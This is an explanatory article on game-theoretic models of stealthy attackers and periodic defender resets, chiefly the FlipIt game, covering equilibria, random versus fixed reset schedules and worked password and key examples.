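# Game-theoretic models of stealthy persistent attackers and periodic defender resets

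## Hidden intruders and scheduled resets

Game-theoretic models of stealthy attackers describe a contest over a computer system, a password or a cryptographic key. The attacker can seize the resource without the defender noticing. The defender can take it back, but cannot tell beforehand whether the attacker has it. Researchers built these models to work out how often an organisation should change its passwords, replace its keys and rebuild its machines when nothing appears to be wrong.

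In this literature, a *takeover* is an attacker's move that gains control of the resource unnoticed. A *reset* is any action a defender takes to restore control without knowing whether it has been lost. Resetting too often and resetting too rarely both cost money, because the defender either rebuilds clean servers for little benefit or may leave an intruder in place for months. It is hard to learn the right frequency from experience, because a wasted reset can look exactly like a useful one. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) points out that someone who resets a password does not learn from the reset whether anybody had stolen the old one.

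The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes "non-persistence" in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. An organisation using this safeguard starts parts of its system from a known state and shuts them down again, either after each session or at a set frequency. According to NIST, the organisation then doesn't have to establish first whether a compromise has occurred, which is often hard to do. NIST advises refreshing often enough to stop an attack from spreading or having its intended effect, but not so often that the system becomes unstable. It leaves each organisation to choose the exact frequency.

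### The attacker

The security industry calls the opponent in these models an *advanced persistent threat*, or APT. NIST applies the term to the highly skilled teams that governments employ to attack other countries. NIST's *advanced persistent threat* glossary entry starts with expertise and large resources, but the persistence and adaptability it lists later matter more for the mathematics. An APT pursues its aims repeatedly over a long period, so removing it once does not end the contest, because it can benefit from returning. It also adapts to the defender's efforts, so it may learn and exploit a reset schedule.

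Van Dijk and colleagues describe human operators who accept slower progress through a network to keep their footprint small, since detection can quickly set back or ruin an attack. Defenders who find an intruder often hide the discovery as well, so that the intruder does not switch methods and escape detection again.

### What a reset removes

Changing a password makes a stolen copy useless, but it does not remove software the attacker has installed or invalidate other credentials the attacker has copied. The attacker discovers the change at the next failed login, while the defender learns nothing about the attacker from making it.

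Key rotation serves the same purpose for cryptographic keys by regularly replacing them with new ones. How much a stolen key exposes outside its own period depends on the scheme. Van Dijk and colleagues note that forward-secure protocols protect the keys of earlier periods but not of later ones. Key-insulated and intrusion-resilient schemes protect both, but require a second party to take part in the updates. A thief with a decryption key can read messages quietly for as long as the key lasts, while a thief with a signing key risks detection whenever a forged message reaches someone who finds it odd.

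Refreshing from a clean image goes further. The defender discards a running virtual machine (a simulated computer) and starts a new one from a stored copy. This removes anything the intruder installed on the old one. Passwords stolen from that machine still work, though, and the new machine will have the flaw that let the intruder in if the stored copy has it. An attacker who tampered with the stored copy would return with every refresh, which is a good reason for NIST's advice to take the software from write-once media or secure offline storage.

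A full rebuild means wiping a physical machine and reinstalling all its software. It removes much the same things as a refresh but takes more labour and interrupts work for longer. Van Dijk and colleagues saw great promise in virtual machines because they make a thorough reset easy. Patching is easier still but weaker. Reinstallation will recover a machine from a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw for which no patch yet exists, but patching will not. Across a whole organisation, a single "reset" may be a campaign that covers every machine, password and critical server.

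Even a campaign on that scale can fall short of *eviction*, the removal of an intruder and every known way back in. Any access or knowledge that the intruder keeps through a reset is a *foothold*. The simplest models assume that a reset leaves no foothold. This is a strong assumption, and much of the later work drops it.

### Turning money into time

Resets and attacks cost money, but the players compete for time in control. To make the two comparable, a player's *move cost* is defined as the price of a move divided by what a unit of time in control is worth to that player. It is written k0 for the defender and k1 for the attacker.

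Suppose that control of a system is worth $1 million a day to each side, that a reset costs the defender $2 million, and that an attack costs the attacker $10 million. Then

k0 = $2 million ÷ $1 million per day = 2 days

k1 = $10 million ÷ $1 million per day = 10 days.

These two numbers are the running example from here on. They are illustrative; nobody measured them at a real organisation.

Each side converts its costs into days using its own valuation of the system. If the system became worth $5 million a day to the attacker, the same $10 million attack would equal only 2 days of control. So k1 falls when attacks get cheaper or when the target becomes more valuable to the attacker. Likewise, a $2 million reset equals fewer days of control for an organisation that has more to lose.

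A player's *benefit* is the long-run fraction of time the player is in control, minus the player's average spending on moves. A defender in the example who resets every 40 days spends 2/40, or 5%, of the value of control, so their benefit is at most 0.95 even if no attacker appears. A defender who resets weekly spends 2/7, about 29%, which limits the benefit to 0.71. An attacker who strikes once every 40 days must control the system at least a quarter of the time to avoid a negative benefit.

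The arithmetic assumes that ten days of control are worth ten times as much as one day. This is reasonable for an intruder who reads a company's mail as it arrives, but much less reasonable for one who wants to copy a single file and leave.

### The game theory, with a small example

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, such as "reset every Sunday whatever happens".

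A smaller version of the running example lasts four weeks. The defender begins in control. The attacker either attacks once, at the start, or stays out. The defender has three options: never reset, reset weekly (after days 7, 14 and 21), or reset daily (27 times, since a reset on the last evening would be pointless). The table gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second, both in days' worth of control.

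| | Attack | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Never reset | 0, 18 | 28, 0 |
| Reset weekly | 15, −3 | 22, 0 |
| Reset daily | −27, −9 | −26, 0 |

For example, if the defender resets weekly and the attacker attacks, the attacker holds the system for 7 days. Subtracting 10 days for the attack gives the attacker a payoff of −3. The defender holds the system for the other 21 days, and subtracting 2 days for each of three resets gives the defender a payoff of 15.

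A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the attacker attacks, the defender's best response is to reset weekly, which yields 15 rather than the 0 or −27 from the other options. If the attacker stays out, the best response is never to reset. Daily resets are a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other strategy does better whatever the opponent chooses. Weekly resets do better in both columns, so the defender can rule out daily resets without predicting what the attacker will do.

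A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No single cell of this table is an equilibrium. If the defender never resets, the attacker attacks, so the defender switches to weekly resets. The attacker then prefers to stay out, and the defender stops resetting to save money. An equilibrium therefore requires the players to choose at random. The defender resets weekly with probability 6/7 and never with probability 1/7, and the attacker attacks with probability 2/7. An attack then earns 6/7 × (−3) + 1/7 × 18 = 0, the same as staying out, and the defender expects 20 days from either plan, so neither player has a reason to change.

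The analysis so far assumes that neither side sees the other's choice in time to react. In a *Stackelberg game*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed firms that move in sequence in 1934, one player commits to a strategy first and the other observes it and responds. If the defender publicly commits to weekly resets, the attacker would get −3 from attacking and 0 from staying out, so it stays out, and the defender gets 22 days instead of 20. Resetting often enough to make every attack a net loss is called *driving the attacker out*. The defender can do slightly better by committing to choose weekly resets at random, with a probability just above 6/7. If the attacker knows this probability but not the outcome of the draw, staying out is still its better choice, and the defender expects almost 22.9 days.

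The schedule's weakness is that it deters only an attacker who believes the defender will stick to it. Once the attacker has gone, the defender could gain 6 days by quietly cancelling the resets, and a finance department that has seen no intrusion for two years will notice that it could.

The table also covers only one attack, at a fixed time. In the full games, both sides choose when to act, with no time limit, and the reset frequency that drives an attacker out is different.

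### Where the models came from

The problem of when to act against an opponent whose moves are invisible is older than computer security. In the late 1940s, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, began to study duels. *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*, a classroom activity sheet, reproduces Blackwell's recollection of how this work started. Two people walk towards each other, each with one bullet, and anyone who fires and misses has to keep walking. Waiting gives a duelist a better shot but also gives the opponent a chance to fire first.

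With noisy guns, a player who fires first wins with the probability of a hit. A player who lets the other fire first wins whenever that shot misses, because they can then hold fire until a hit is certain. So each should fire once their chance of hitting equals the opponent's chance of missing, which for equal marksmen is the distance at which both hit half the time. Blackwell then considered silent guns, where "if you fire, the other fellow doesn't know, unless he's been hit". The rule fails in this case because a player can no longer tell whether the opponent has a bullet left.

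Bellman and Blackwell (1949), in *A Bomber-Fighter Duel*, studied a fighter with a single burst of rockets attacking a bomber that fires intermittently. Shapley (1949), in *Note on Duels with Continuous Firing*, proved that in certain duels the players need not randomise if they can vary their rate of fire continuously. A hidden takeover closely resembles a silent shot in a duel, but a duel ends when a player is hit or the bullets run out, while control of a computer network can change hands indefinitely.

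These models also draw on cryptography, whose proofs usually begin by assuming that the keys are secret. In *Illegitimi non carborundum*, a 2011 talk at the CRYPTO conference, the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest compared this to the Maginot Line, because designers work hard to make and distribute good keys and then trust that no enemy will steal one. Researchers had already weakened the assumption. Secret sharing, from 1979, splits a key so that a thief needs several pieces of it. Proactive cryptography, from the 1990s, renews the pieces at intervals so that old ones become useless, which is in effect a scheduled reset. Leakage-resilient schemes tolerate a steady partial loss. Rivest objected that, with few exceptions, this work still assumed an adversary who could not steal everything at once. Some practitioners had already stopped relying on such assumptions. Van Dijk and colleagues quote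 the head of the information assurance directorate at the US National Security Agency as saying that the agency assumes intruders have already compromised parts of its systems.

In 2011, a break-in at the security company RSA prompted Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels and Alina Oprea, who worked at RSA's own laboratories, to devise a new model with Rivest. They write that the intruders' ultimate aim was reportedly to steal military secrets or intellectual property from organisations that relied on RSA's authentication tokens. Their model, FlipIt, is a game in which either player can seize a resource at any time, with a penalty for each move, and the other doesn't find out immediately. Rivest presented it in the CRYPTO talk that August, and the full paper appeared online in October 2012.

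Rivest called a move that changes who has control a "flip" and a move that changes nothing a "flop", and observed that players who cannot see the state of the game will inevitably make some flops. For a defender, a flop is a reset of a system that was already clean. The game has remained a common starting point for work on persistent attackers. For example, *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the version in which both sides move at equal intervals.

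## The FlipIt game with resets at fixed intervals

In FlipIt, a defender and an attacker compete for sole control of one resource. Time is continuous, starts at zero and has no end. The defender starts in control. Either player may move at any moment, at a fixed cost per move. Every move succeeds, and whoever moved last has control until the other moves. If both move at the same instant, control does not change.

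Van Dijk and colleagues describe FlipIt as a game with two control panels, each with one button and one light. Pressing the button takes control of the resource. The light flashes if the other player had control and stays dark if the press was wasted. Neither player can see the other's panel, so a player can learn the state of the game only by moving, which lowers that player's score. In the basic version, both players ignore the light and follow schedules they set before the game starts.

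Write a0 for the defender's move rate, meaning the average number of resets per day, and a1 for the attacker's. Over a long game,

defender's benefit = defender's share of time in control − k0 × a0

attacker's benefit = attacker's share of time in control − k1 × a1.

The two players' shares of control add up to 1, but their benefits add up to less because what one player spends on moves does not go to the other. Each player's spending rate is its cost per move multiplied by its rate of moves. The shares of control depend on how the two players' moves are timed relative to each other.

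### Shares of control

On a fixed-interval schedule, a player makes the first move at a random time within the first interval and then moves at equal intervals. The random start matters because an attacker who knew that resets fell at midnight on the first of each month could attack one minute later and control the system for almost the whole month.

Suppose the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, so the gap between resets (1/a0 days) is no longer than the gap between attacks (1/a1 days). Consider any one gap between resets.

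1. The attacker moves at most once in this gap, because its own moves are at least that far apart.
2. The probability that it moves at all is the ratio of the two gaps, which is a1/a0.
3. Because of the random start, the attack is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap. On average it falls in the middle, and the attacker then has control for the remaining half.

The attacker's share of control is therefore a1/a0 × 1/2 = a1/(2·a0), and the defender's is 1 − a1/(2·a0). With resets every 20 days and attacks every 100, one in five gaps between resets contains an attack. The attacker has control for half of that gap on average, or 10% of the time overall.

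If the attacker plays faster, the same argument applies with the roles reversed. The defender's share is a0/(2·a1) and the attacker's is 1 − a0/(2·a1). At equal rates, both formulas give each player half.

These figures are averages over the random starts, and a single game can fail to converge to them however long it runs. In the example, 100 is a multiple of 20, so every attack lands at the same point in the reset cycle. An attacker whose attacks land just after a reset has control for 20 days in every 100, while one whose attacks land just before a reset has almost none. Van Dijk and colleagues fix this by having a player draw a new random start at moves 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The redraws become rarer, but there are enough of them for the average over a long game to converge to the formula's value.

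### The equilibrium

As long as the attacker moves less often than the defender, each attack costs k1 and gains control for half a reset interval on average. In the running example k1 is 10 days, so an attack breaks even when the defender resets every 20 days. In the four-week game the break-even interval would have been only 10 days, because the attacker struck at the start of an interval and kept control for all of it. Here the attacker can't time its attacks that way, because it does not know when the last reset happened.

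If the defender resets more often than every 20 days, every attack loses money and the attacker's best response is to stay out. If the defender resets less often, every attack makes a profit, so the attacker should speed up. Once it is moving faster than the defender, some of its attacks hit a system it already has, and the gains shrink. Its benefit is then

1 − a0/(2·a1) − k1·a1,

which is highest when a1 = √(a0/(2·k1)). Against a defender who resets every 80 days, for example, the attacker does best by attacking every 40. It has control 75% of the time, spends 25% on attacks and ends with a benefit of 0.5.

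If the attack rate a1 is not too high, the defender's best reset rate is a0 = √(a1/(2·k0)). At that rate, the time lost to the attacker, a1/(2·a0), equals the cost of resets, k0·a0. The defender should reset more often if the lost time exceeds the reset cost, and less often if it is smaller.

In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. If the slower player's moves made a profit, that player would speed up until they were no longer the slower one. If the moves made a loss, the slower player would stop, and the other, now unopposed, would stop too, which would make it worthwhile for the first to start again. Each of the slower player's moves must therefore break even, which means that the faster player's interval is twice the slower player's move cost. The player with the higher move cost is always the slower one, and that player's benefit is zero because the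 gain from time in control equals the cost of the moves.

Theorem 1 of van Dijk and colleagues gives the equilibrium for each case:

- If k0 < k1, the defender resets every 2·k1 days and the attacker attacks every 2·k1²/k0 days. The defender's benefit is 1 − k0/k1 and the attacker's is 0.
- If k0 = k1, both players move every 2·k0 days, each has control half the time, and both benefits are 0.
- If k0 > k1, the defender resets every 2·k0²/k1 days and the attacker attacks every 2·k0 days. The defender's benefit is 0 and the attacker's is 1 − k1/k0.

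The first row of the table is the running example, and the last row swaps its costs.

| Reset cost k0 (days) | Attack cost k1 (days) | Days between resets | Days between attacks | Defender's control | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 90% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 95% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 400 | 95% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
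| 10 | 2 | 100 | 20 | 10% | 0 | 0.8 |

In the running example, the attacker is in control 10% of the time, which lowers the defender's payoff from 1 to 0.9. Resets lower it by another 0.1, to 0.8. The attacker's net payoff is zero because it spends as much on moves as it gains from control.

When the attacker attacks every 100 days, it only breaks even, but neither side wants to change its rate. If it attacked every 400 days, the defender would reset every 40 days, and each attack would gain 20 days of control for a cost of 10. If it attacked every 25 days, the defender would reset every 10 days, and each attack would gain only 5 days. Because an attacker who breaks even has no positive reason to choose the 100-day rate, or to play at all, I would trust the model's reset interval more than its forecast of how often attacks will come.

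Halving the reset cost, as in the second row, does not change how often the defender resets, because the defender's interval depends only on the attacker's cost, but it makes the attacker move half as often. Doubling the attack cost, as in the third row, benefits the defender exactly as much as halving the reset cost. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues recommend doing both in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*. To raise the attack cost, they suggest splitting a key or sensitive file across several servers so that an attacker learns nothing unless they control every server. This multiplies the cost of an attack by the number of servers.

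With the costs swapped, the defender controls the system a tenth of the time, but its resets cost as much as that control is worth, so it would do equally well to give the system up. To drive this attacker out, the defender would have to reset more often than every 4 days. Since each reset costs as much as 10 days of control is worth, that would cost more than 2.5 times the value of the system.

### Why equal gaps beat irregular ones

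So far the model has allowed both players only equal intervals between moves. Theorem 4 justifies this restriction for games in which neither player gets feedback during play. It covers renewal schedules, which draw each gap between moves independently from one probability distribution. Among renewal schedules with the same average rate, equal gaps give a player the highest benefit against any opponent who uses a renewal or fixed-interval schedule. Every irregular renewal schedule is therefore dominated, and once both players discard the dominated schedules, only the fixed-interval game remains.

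Irregular resets give the attacker more time in control than fixed ones at the same average rate, because an attack is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one. Suppose the defender tosses a coin after each reset and waits either 10 days or 30. The average gap is still 20 days and the resets cost the same. But the 30-day gaps take up three quarters of the time, so three attacks in four land in one and gain 15 days of control on average. The fourth lands in a 10-day gap and gains 5 on average. The overall average is 12.5 days, compared with 10 under a fixed 20-day gap, so an attack that would only break even against fixed resets now makes a profit.

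The proof generalises this by looking at the time since each player's last move. The defender has control whenever the last reset is more recent than the last attack, so the defender wants the time since the last reset to be short as often as possible. With one reset every 20 days on average, the chance that the last reset happened on any particular past day is at most 1 in 20, and it is no higher for earlier days, because a later reset may have come in between. Equal gaps keep the chance at 1 in 20 for each of the last 20 days and at zero before that. The coin-tossing defender has the same 1 in 20 for each of the last 10 days, but only 1 in 40 for each of the 20 days before. No schedule with the same average rate makes a recent last reset more likely than equal gaps do.

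A more extreme case is a defender whose chance of resetting is the same at every moment, however long ago the last reset was. If these resets also come every 20 days on average, an attacker who moves every 100 days has control 19.9% of the time, almost double its share when the gaps between resets are equal. The defender's benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

Van Dijk and colleagues left open whether equal gaps also beat schedules outside this class, such as those where each gap depends on the one before it. The condition about feedback matters more in practice, because an attacker who can find out when the last reset happened can predict the next one if the gaps are equal. Irregular gaps then give the defender an advantage.

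### Testing the assumptions

Van Dijk and colleagues use FlipIt to model attackers who want persistent control of a system, which they distinguish from a "one-time mission". FlipIt assumes that value is proportional to time in control, which fails for an intruder on a one-time mission, who may finish before the first reset. In *FlipLeakage*, Farhang and Grossklags (2016) study an intermediate case, in which information leaks gradually.

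FlipIt also treats every takeover as instant, although a real intrusion can take weeks of preparation. *Mitigating Covert Compromises* (Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, 2013) models attacks that take a random amount of time, and a reset aborts any attack in progress. The attacker notices each reset at once, and its best response is either to start again immediately or never to attack. If the defender resets at all, fixed intervals are still the best response. Suppose an attack in the running example always takes 5 days. An attacker who starts right after a reset then has control for 5 days less than the full interval, so the attack breaks even at an interval of 15 days instead of 10. Each extra day that an attack takes lets the defender wait one day longer between resets.

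Laszka and colleagues also add untargeted attacks to the game, such as those that recruit computers into spam networks. These attacks give the defender a reason to keep resetting after driving out the targeted attacker. If they are damaging enough, there is an equilibrium in which the defender resets at fixed intervals because of them and the targeted attacker stays away. Without enough untargeted attacks, the game may have no equilibrium when attacks are too expensive to be worth making.

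Fixed intervals also remain effective in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015), where both players have strictly limited resources and the attacker sees everything the defender does. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) divides the delay into three parts: the time an attack needs, the time the defender needs to detect it, and the time a reset takes. The paper derives distributions for some of these times from data, but describes the available timing data as insufficient.

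Other models don't assume that a reset removes everything the attacker has gained. *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) gives the defender two kinds of move. The one that costs less takes back control but leaves the attacker with what it has learned, so its next attack is likely to succeed sooner. The one that costs more also removes that knowledge. *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing* (Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues, 2019) describes another variant, in which the attacker keeps part of the resource after every reset.

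The formula is hard to apply because the defender's interval depends entirely on the attacker's cost, which the defender cannot observe. Overestimating this cost does the defender much more harm than underestimating it. If an attack costs 10 days and the defender believes it costs 5, the defender resets every 10 days, the attacker stays out, and the defender's benefit is 0.8, the same as in the equilibrium. If an attack costs 5 days and the defender believes it costs 10, the defender resets every 20 days. An attacker who works this out does best by attacking about every 14 days, and has control 65% of the time. The defender's benefit is then 0.25, compared with 0.6 for a correct estimate. At these costs, a defender who is unsure should assume the lower attack cost.

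*When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) studies a defender who does not know the game's parameters in advance and must learn when to reset. The attacker starts a new attack right after each reset, and the attack takes a random time from a distribution that the defender does not know. At the end of each interval, the defender finds out whether an attack succeeded and, if so, how long it took. From this the defender can also calculate what it would have lost with any shorter interval. The algorithm therefore tries the longest interval still under consideration and uses the result to discard intervals that are clearly worse than others. With a finite list of intervals to choose from, its total extra loss compared with the best fixed interval grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

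This works only if the defender sees many successful attacks. Zheng and colleagues have in mind companies such as Facebook, which, according to a 2011 report they cite, received about 600,000 compromised logins a day and could pool the data. An organisation with one patient intruder may observe no attacks and so have nothing to learn from. Costs can also change during the game. In *Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags, 2015), both the cost and the effectiveness of a move depend on when a player makes it.

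Finally, FlipIt never ends, and a day of control in ten years' time counts as much as a day now. With attacks every 100 days, a year contains only three or four, so the defender's actual share of control in that year could differ noticeably from 90%. Merlevede and colleagues keep the endless game but discount future gains and costs at a constant rate. The defender then benefits from starting in control, when the resource is worth most, and fixed intervals are no longer always optimal. *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing* (2023) extends this analysis to a more flexible form of discounting. *FlipDyn with Control* (2023) gives the game a fixed number of steps. At each step, both players choose whether to attempt a takeover or stay idle, and their best choices depend on the state of the system and how many steps remain.

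## What the attacker knows about the reset schedule

In the fixed-interval equilibrium, each player knows what a move costs the other side, but neither sees the other's schedule. Real attackers often know more, because organisations publish their password policies and an intruder whose stolen password stops working can infer that somebody has changed it. The defender's best schedule depends on how much of this the attacker can learn, and one kind of attacker knowledge helps the defender.

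### When the defender announces a rate

If the defender announces and commits to a reset rate but hides the dates, the attacker chooses the attack rate with the highest payoff. This is a Stackelberg game, a model security researchers also use to decide which of many targets to guard. Van Dijk and colleagues solve it in their Theorem 5 by comparing two plans.

Under one plan, the defender deters the attacker by resetting slightly more often than every 2·k1 days, the interval at which attacks break even. The defender then always has control and its only expense is the resets, so its benefit is just under 1 − k0/(2·k1).

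Under the other plan, the defender resets less often and puts up with attacks. The attacker's best reply to a reset rate a0 is still √(a0/(2·k1)), which leaves the defender with a benefit of

√(a0·k1/2) − k0·a0.

This is highest when a0 = k1/(8·k0²), where it equals k1/(8·k0). If r = k1/k0, the two plans do equally well when r/8 = 1 − 1/(2r), which gives r² − 8r + 4 = 0 and so r = 4 − √12, or about 0.536. (The other solution, about 7.5, doesn't apply because the attacker would already have left.) Driving the attacker out is therefore the better plan whenever an attack costs more than about 0.536 times as much as a reset.

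In the running example, an attack costs five times as much as a reset. If the defender commits to a reset every 19.9 days, an attack gains an average of 9.95 days of control but costs the equivalent of 10 days, so the attacker does not attack. The defender resets at practically the same rate as in the equilibrium, but its benefit is almost 0.9 instead of 0.8.

In the equilibrium, the attacker only breaks even, so shortening the 20-day reset interval by a few hours would be enough to make it leave. The defender would then regain the 10% of the time that the attacker had control. But a defender who hasn't committed to a schedule can't exploit this, because once the attacker has gone, the defender's best response is to stop resetting, and the attacker can work that out. Without a commitment, resetting every 20 days is worthwhile only because an attack comes every 100 days. A binding announcement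 keeps the defender resetting even when the attacks stop.

Commitment helps even a defender with expensive resets. If a reset and an attack both cost 10 days, the defender's benefit rises from 0 to almost 0.5. If a reset costs 10 days and an attack only 2, driving the attacker out isn't worthwhile, and the defender does best to announce a reset every 400 days. The attacker then attacks every 40 days instead of every 20. The defender has control only 5% of the time, half its equilibrium share, but it resets a quarter as often, and its benefit rises from 0 to 0.025. The attacker's benefit also rises, from 0.8 to 0.9, because it makes fewer moves.

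### When the attacker learns the date of the last reset

Each time a last-move attacker moves, it learns exactly when the defender last reset. If the defender resets at a fixed interval, one such observation is enough to predict every later reset. The attacker then moves just after each reset and has control almost all the time.

If the defender in the running example keeps its 20-day interval, each attack now gains 20 days of control for a cost of 10. The attacker's benefit is 0.5 and the defender's is −0.1, so the defender would do better never to reset. To drive this attacker out, the defender has to make the interval shorter than k1, which is 10 days. This means resetting twice as often as it would against an attacker who doesn't know the dates, and it leaves the defender with a benefit of just under 0.8.

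The defender has little room for error. With a reset interval of 9.9 days, the attacker stays out and the defender's benefit is 0.8, but at 10.1 days the attacker has control all the time and the benefit falls to −0.2. Since k1 is the defender's guess about the attacker's costs and priorities, an optimistic guess could leave the attacker in permanent control.

The attacker must attack once to learn the schedule, and that first attack may lose money. Van Dijk and colleagues examined a "greedy" attacker, who considers only the return up to its next move. If the defender resets every 40 days, the greedy attacker's first attack has a one-in-four chance of landing in the last 10 days of the cycle. In that case the attacker can't recover its costs before the next reset, and it gives up. A more patient attacker would accept the loss and continue, because it now knows the schedule.

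### Random resets

The defender can counter this by making the next reset unpredictable. The schedule mentioned earlier does this most fully, because the chance of a reset is the same at every moment. The gaps between resets follow an exponential distribution, and λ is the average number of resets per day.

Suppose the attacker moves and learns that the last reset was y days ago. The likelihood that the next one comes in x days is the likelihood of a gap of x + y days, divided by the probability that the gap is longer than y days:

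λe^(−λ(x+y)) ÷ e^(−λy) = λe^(−λx).

When the times between resets are exponentially distributed, the attacker can't use the time of the last reset to predict the next one. It faces the same decision after every attack, so it attacks at fixed intervals (Theorem 6). *QFlip* (2019), which develops a reinforcement-learning player for FlipIt, relies on the same property, which means that a last-move player has no advantage against exponential resets over one who gets no feedback.

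How often the attacker should strike follows from the chance that it still has control t days after an attack, which is e^(−λt). If it attacks every d days, its average share of control is (1 − e^(−λd))/(λd), and it pays k1/d for its attacks. Theorem 7 shows that the best d satisfies

e^(−λd)(1 + λd) = 1 − λ·k1

as long as the average gap between resets, 1/λ, is longer than k1. If it isn't, the attacker should stay out, because the average wait until the next reset is 1/λ and no attack can be expected to gain more than that.

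In the running example, random resets every 10 days on average therefore drive out a last-move attacker and give the defender a benefit of 0.8. A fixed interval of just under 10 days does equally well, but the random schedule is much safer if the defender has misjudged the attacker. Suppose an attack actually costs 5 days. The attacker then attacks after every reset on the fixed schedule, and the defender's benefit is −0.2. If the resets are random, the attacker does best by attacking about every 17 days, which gives it control a little under half the time and leaves the defender with a benefit of about 0.3.

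Driving the attacker out this way gives the defender a benefit of 1 − k0/k1, which shrinks towards zero as the cost of a reset approaches the cost of an attack. By Theorem 8, the defender does better to reset rarely and share control once k0 exceeds 0.854·k1. At that threshold, either plan yields a benefit of about 0.15. Just below it, the defender resets every k1 days on average and always has control, while just above it, the defender resets about a fifth as often and has control roughly 30% of the time.

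Random resets protect against an attacker who can learn the reset dates. If the attacker knows only the rate, fixed intervals are usually better. Van Dijk and colleagues write that resets at exponentially distributed random intervals outperform fixed ones against an attacker who knows the rate and type of schedule, whenever an attack costs less than twice as much as a reset. Their theorems contradict this over most of that range. For example, when an attack costs 1.5 times as much as a reset, Theorem 5 gives the fixed schedule a benefit of 0.67, while Theorem 8 gives the random one 0.33.

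### Random resets with a minimum wait

An exponential schedule wastes some resets because they come soon after others, when there is little to recover. Van Dijk and colleagues tried a "delayed exponential" schedule, in which the defender waits a fixed minimum time after each reset and then an additional, exponentially distributed time. In the attacker's best response (Theorem 9), it waits a fixed time of its own between attacks. If it learns on moving that the defender's minimum wait isn't over, it first waits out the remainder, when no reset can occur.

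They had no formula for the resulting benefits, so they searched over minimum waits and reset rates by simulation, running the game 10 times for 100,000 time units at each setting. The table compares how the best schedules of each type perform against a last-move attacker.

| Attack cost ÷ reset cost | Defender's benefit, exponential | Defender's benefit, with minimum wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.082 |
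| 1 | 0.126 | 0.156 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.475 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

At ratios of 1.25 and above, both schedules drive the attacker out, but the one with a minimum wait needs fewer resets. When an attack cost 10 time units and a reset 5, the best schedule had a minimum wait of 12 units followed by a random wait averaging about 6. The average gap between resets was about 18 units, compared with 10 for the exponential schedule.

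An attacker decides whether to attack based on its own costs, so the same schedule should also work in the running example, where an attack costs 10 days. With resets every 18 days on average at a cost of 2 days each, the defender's benefit would be about 0.89. That is almost as good as the announced fixed interval, even though this attacker learns reset dates. The schedule works because the attacker must make a costly attack to learn when the last reset was, and the random part of the wait makes that information out of date before the attacker can use it.

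Nobody had shown that this is the best possible schedule. The search covered a coarse grid, and van Dijk and colleagues left open which random schedule a defender should choose.

### When the attacker sees every reset

*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* and several other successors to FlipIt assume that the attacker sees each reset as it happens. The attacker can then attack immediately and keep control until the next reset, so its average gain per attack equals the average gap between resets, whatever the distribution of the gaps. Attacking is profitable if that average is longer than k1. Randomizing the gaps therefore no longer helps the defender, and a fixed interval just under k1 is as good as any other schedule.

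The table gives the results for the running example.

| What the attacker learns | Schedule | Average days between resets | Defender's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs only; no commitment | Fixed | 20 | 0.8 |
| The announced rate | Fixed | Just under 20 | Almost 0.9 |
| Last reset, on each attack | Fixed | Just under 10 | Almost 0.8 |
| Last reset, on each attack | Exponential | 10 | 0.8 |
| Last reset, on each attack | Minimum wait, then random | 18 | About 0.89 |
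| Every reset, at once | Fixed | Just under 10 | Almost 0.8 |

This literature usually treats password theft as a last-move game, but it may belong in the bottom row. An intruder who reads someone's mail every morning will notice a changed password by the next day without launching another attack. Bowers and colleagues mention a variant in which the attacker can check whether a password still works, but a failed login may trigger an investigation. Changing passwords at random times protects an account only to the extent that such checks are risky or expensive.

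The attacker's knowledge also depends on what it has stolen. According to van Dijk and colleagues, a thief with a decryption key can easily tell when the key has changed, whereas a thief with a signing key finds out only when it sees a signature made with the new one. Bowers and colleagues suggest that a defender might also limit what an intruder can learn by keeping no record of when it cleaned a system. Without those records, however, a break-in is harder to investigate.

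### Prices for passwords and keys

Bowers and colleagues applied these results to two everyday cases. In the first, a company makes its employees change their email passwords every 90 days. The prices used are illustrative and now old. In a 2004 case study, the research firm Gartner put the cost of a help-desk call to reset a password at about $17. In 2008 the security company Symantec reported that stolen email passwords sold for $4 to $30. Bowers and colleagues assumed that an account was worth $2 a day to either side, so k0 is 8.5 days and k1 is between 2 and 15 days.

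Against a last-move attacker, changing the password every 90 days gives the defender no control and costs it about 19 cents a day. Exponential resets do better:

| Price of an attack | Average days between resets | Days between attacks | Defender's benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 289 | 35 | $0.06 |
| $10 | 116 | 38 | $0.14 |
| $18 | 66 | 42 | $0.27 |
| $20 | 10 | No attacks | $0.30 |
| $30 | 15 | No attacks | $0.87 |

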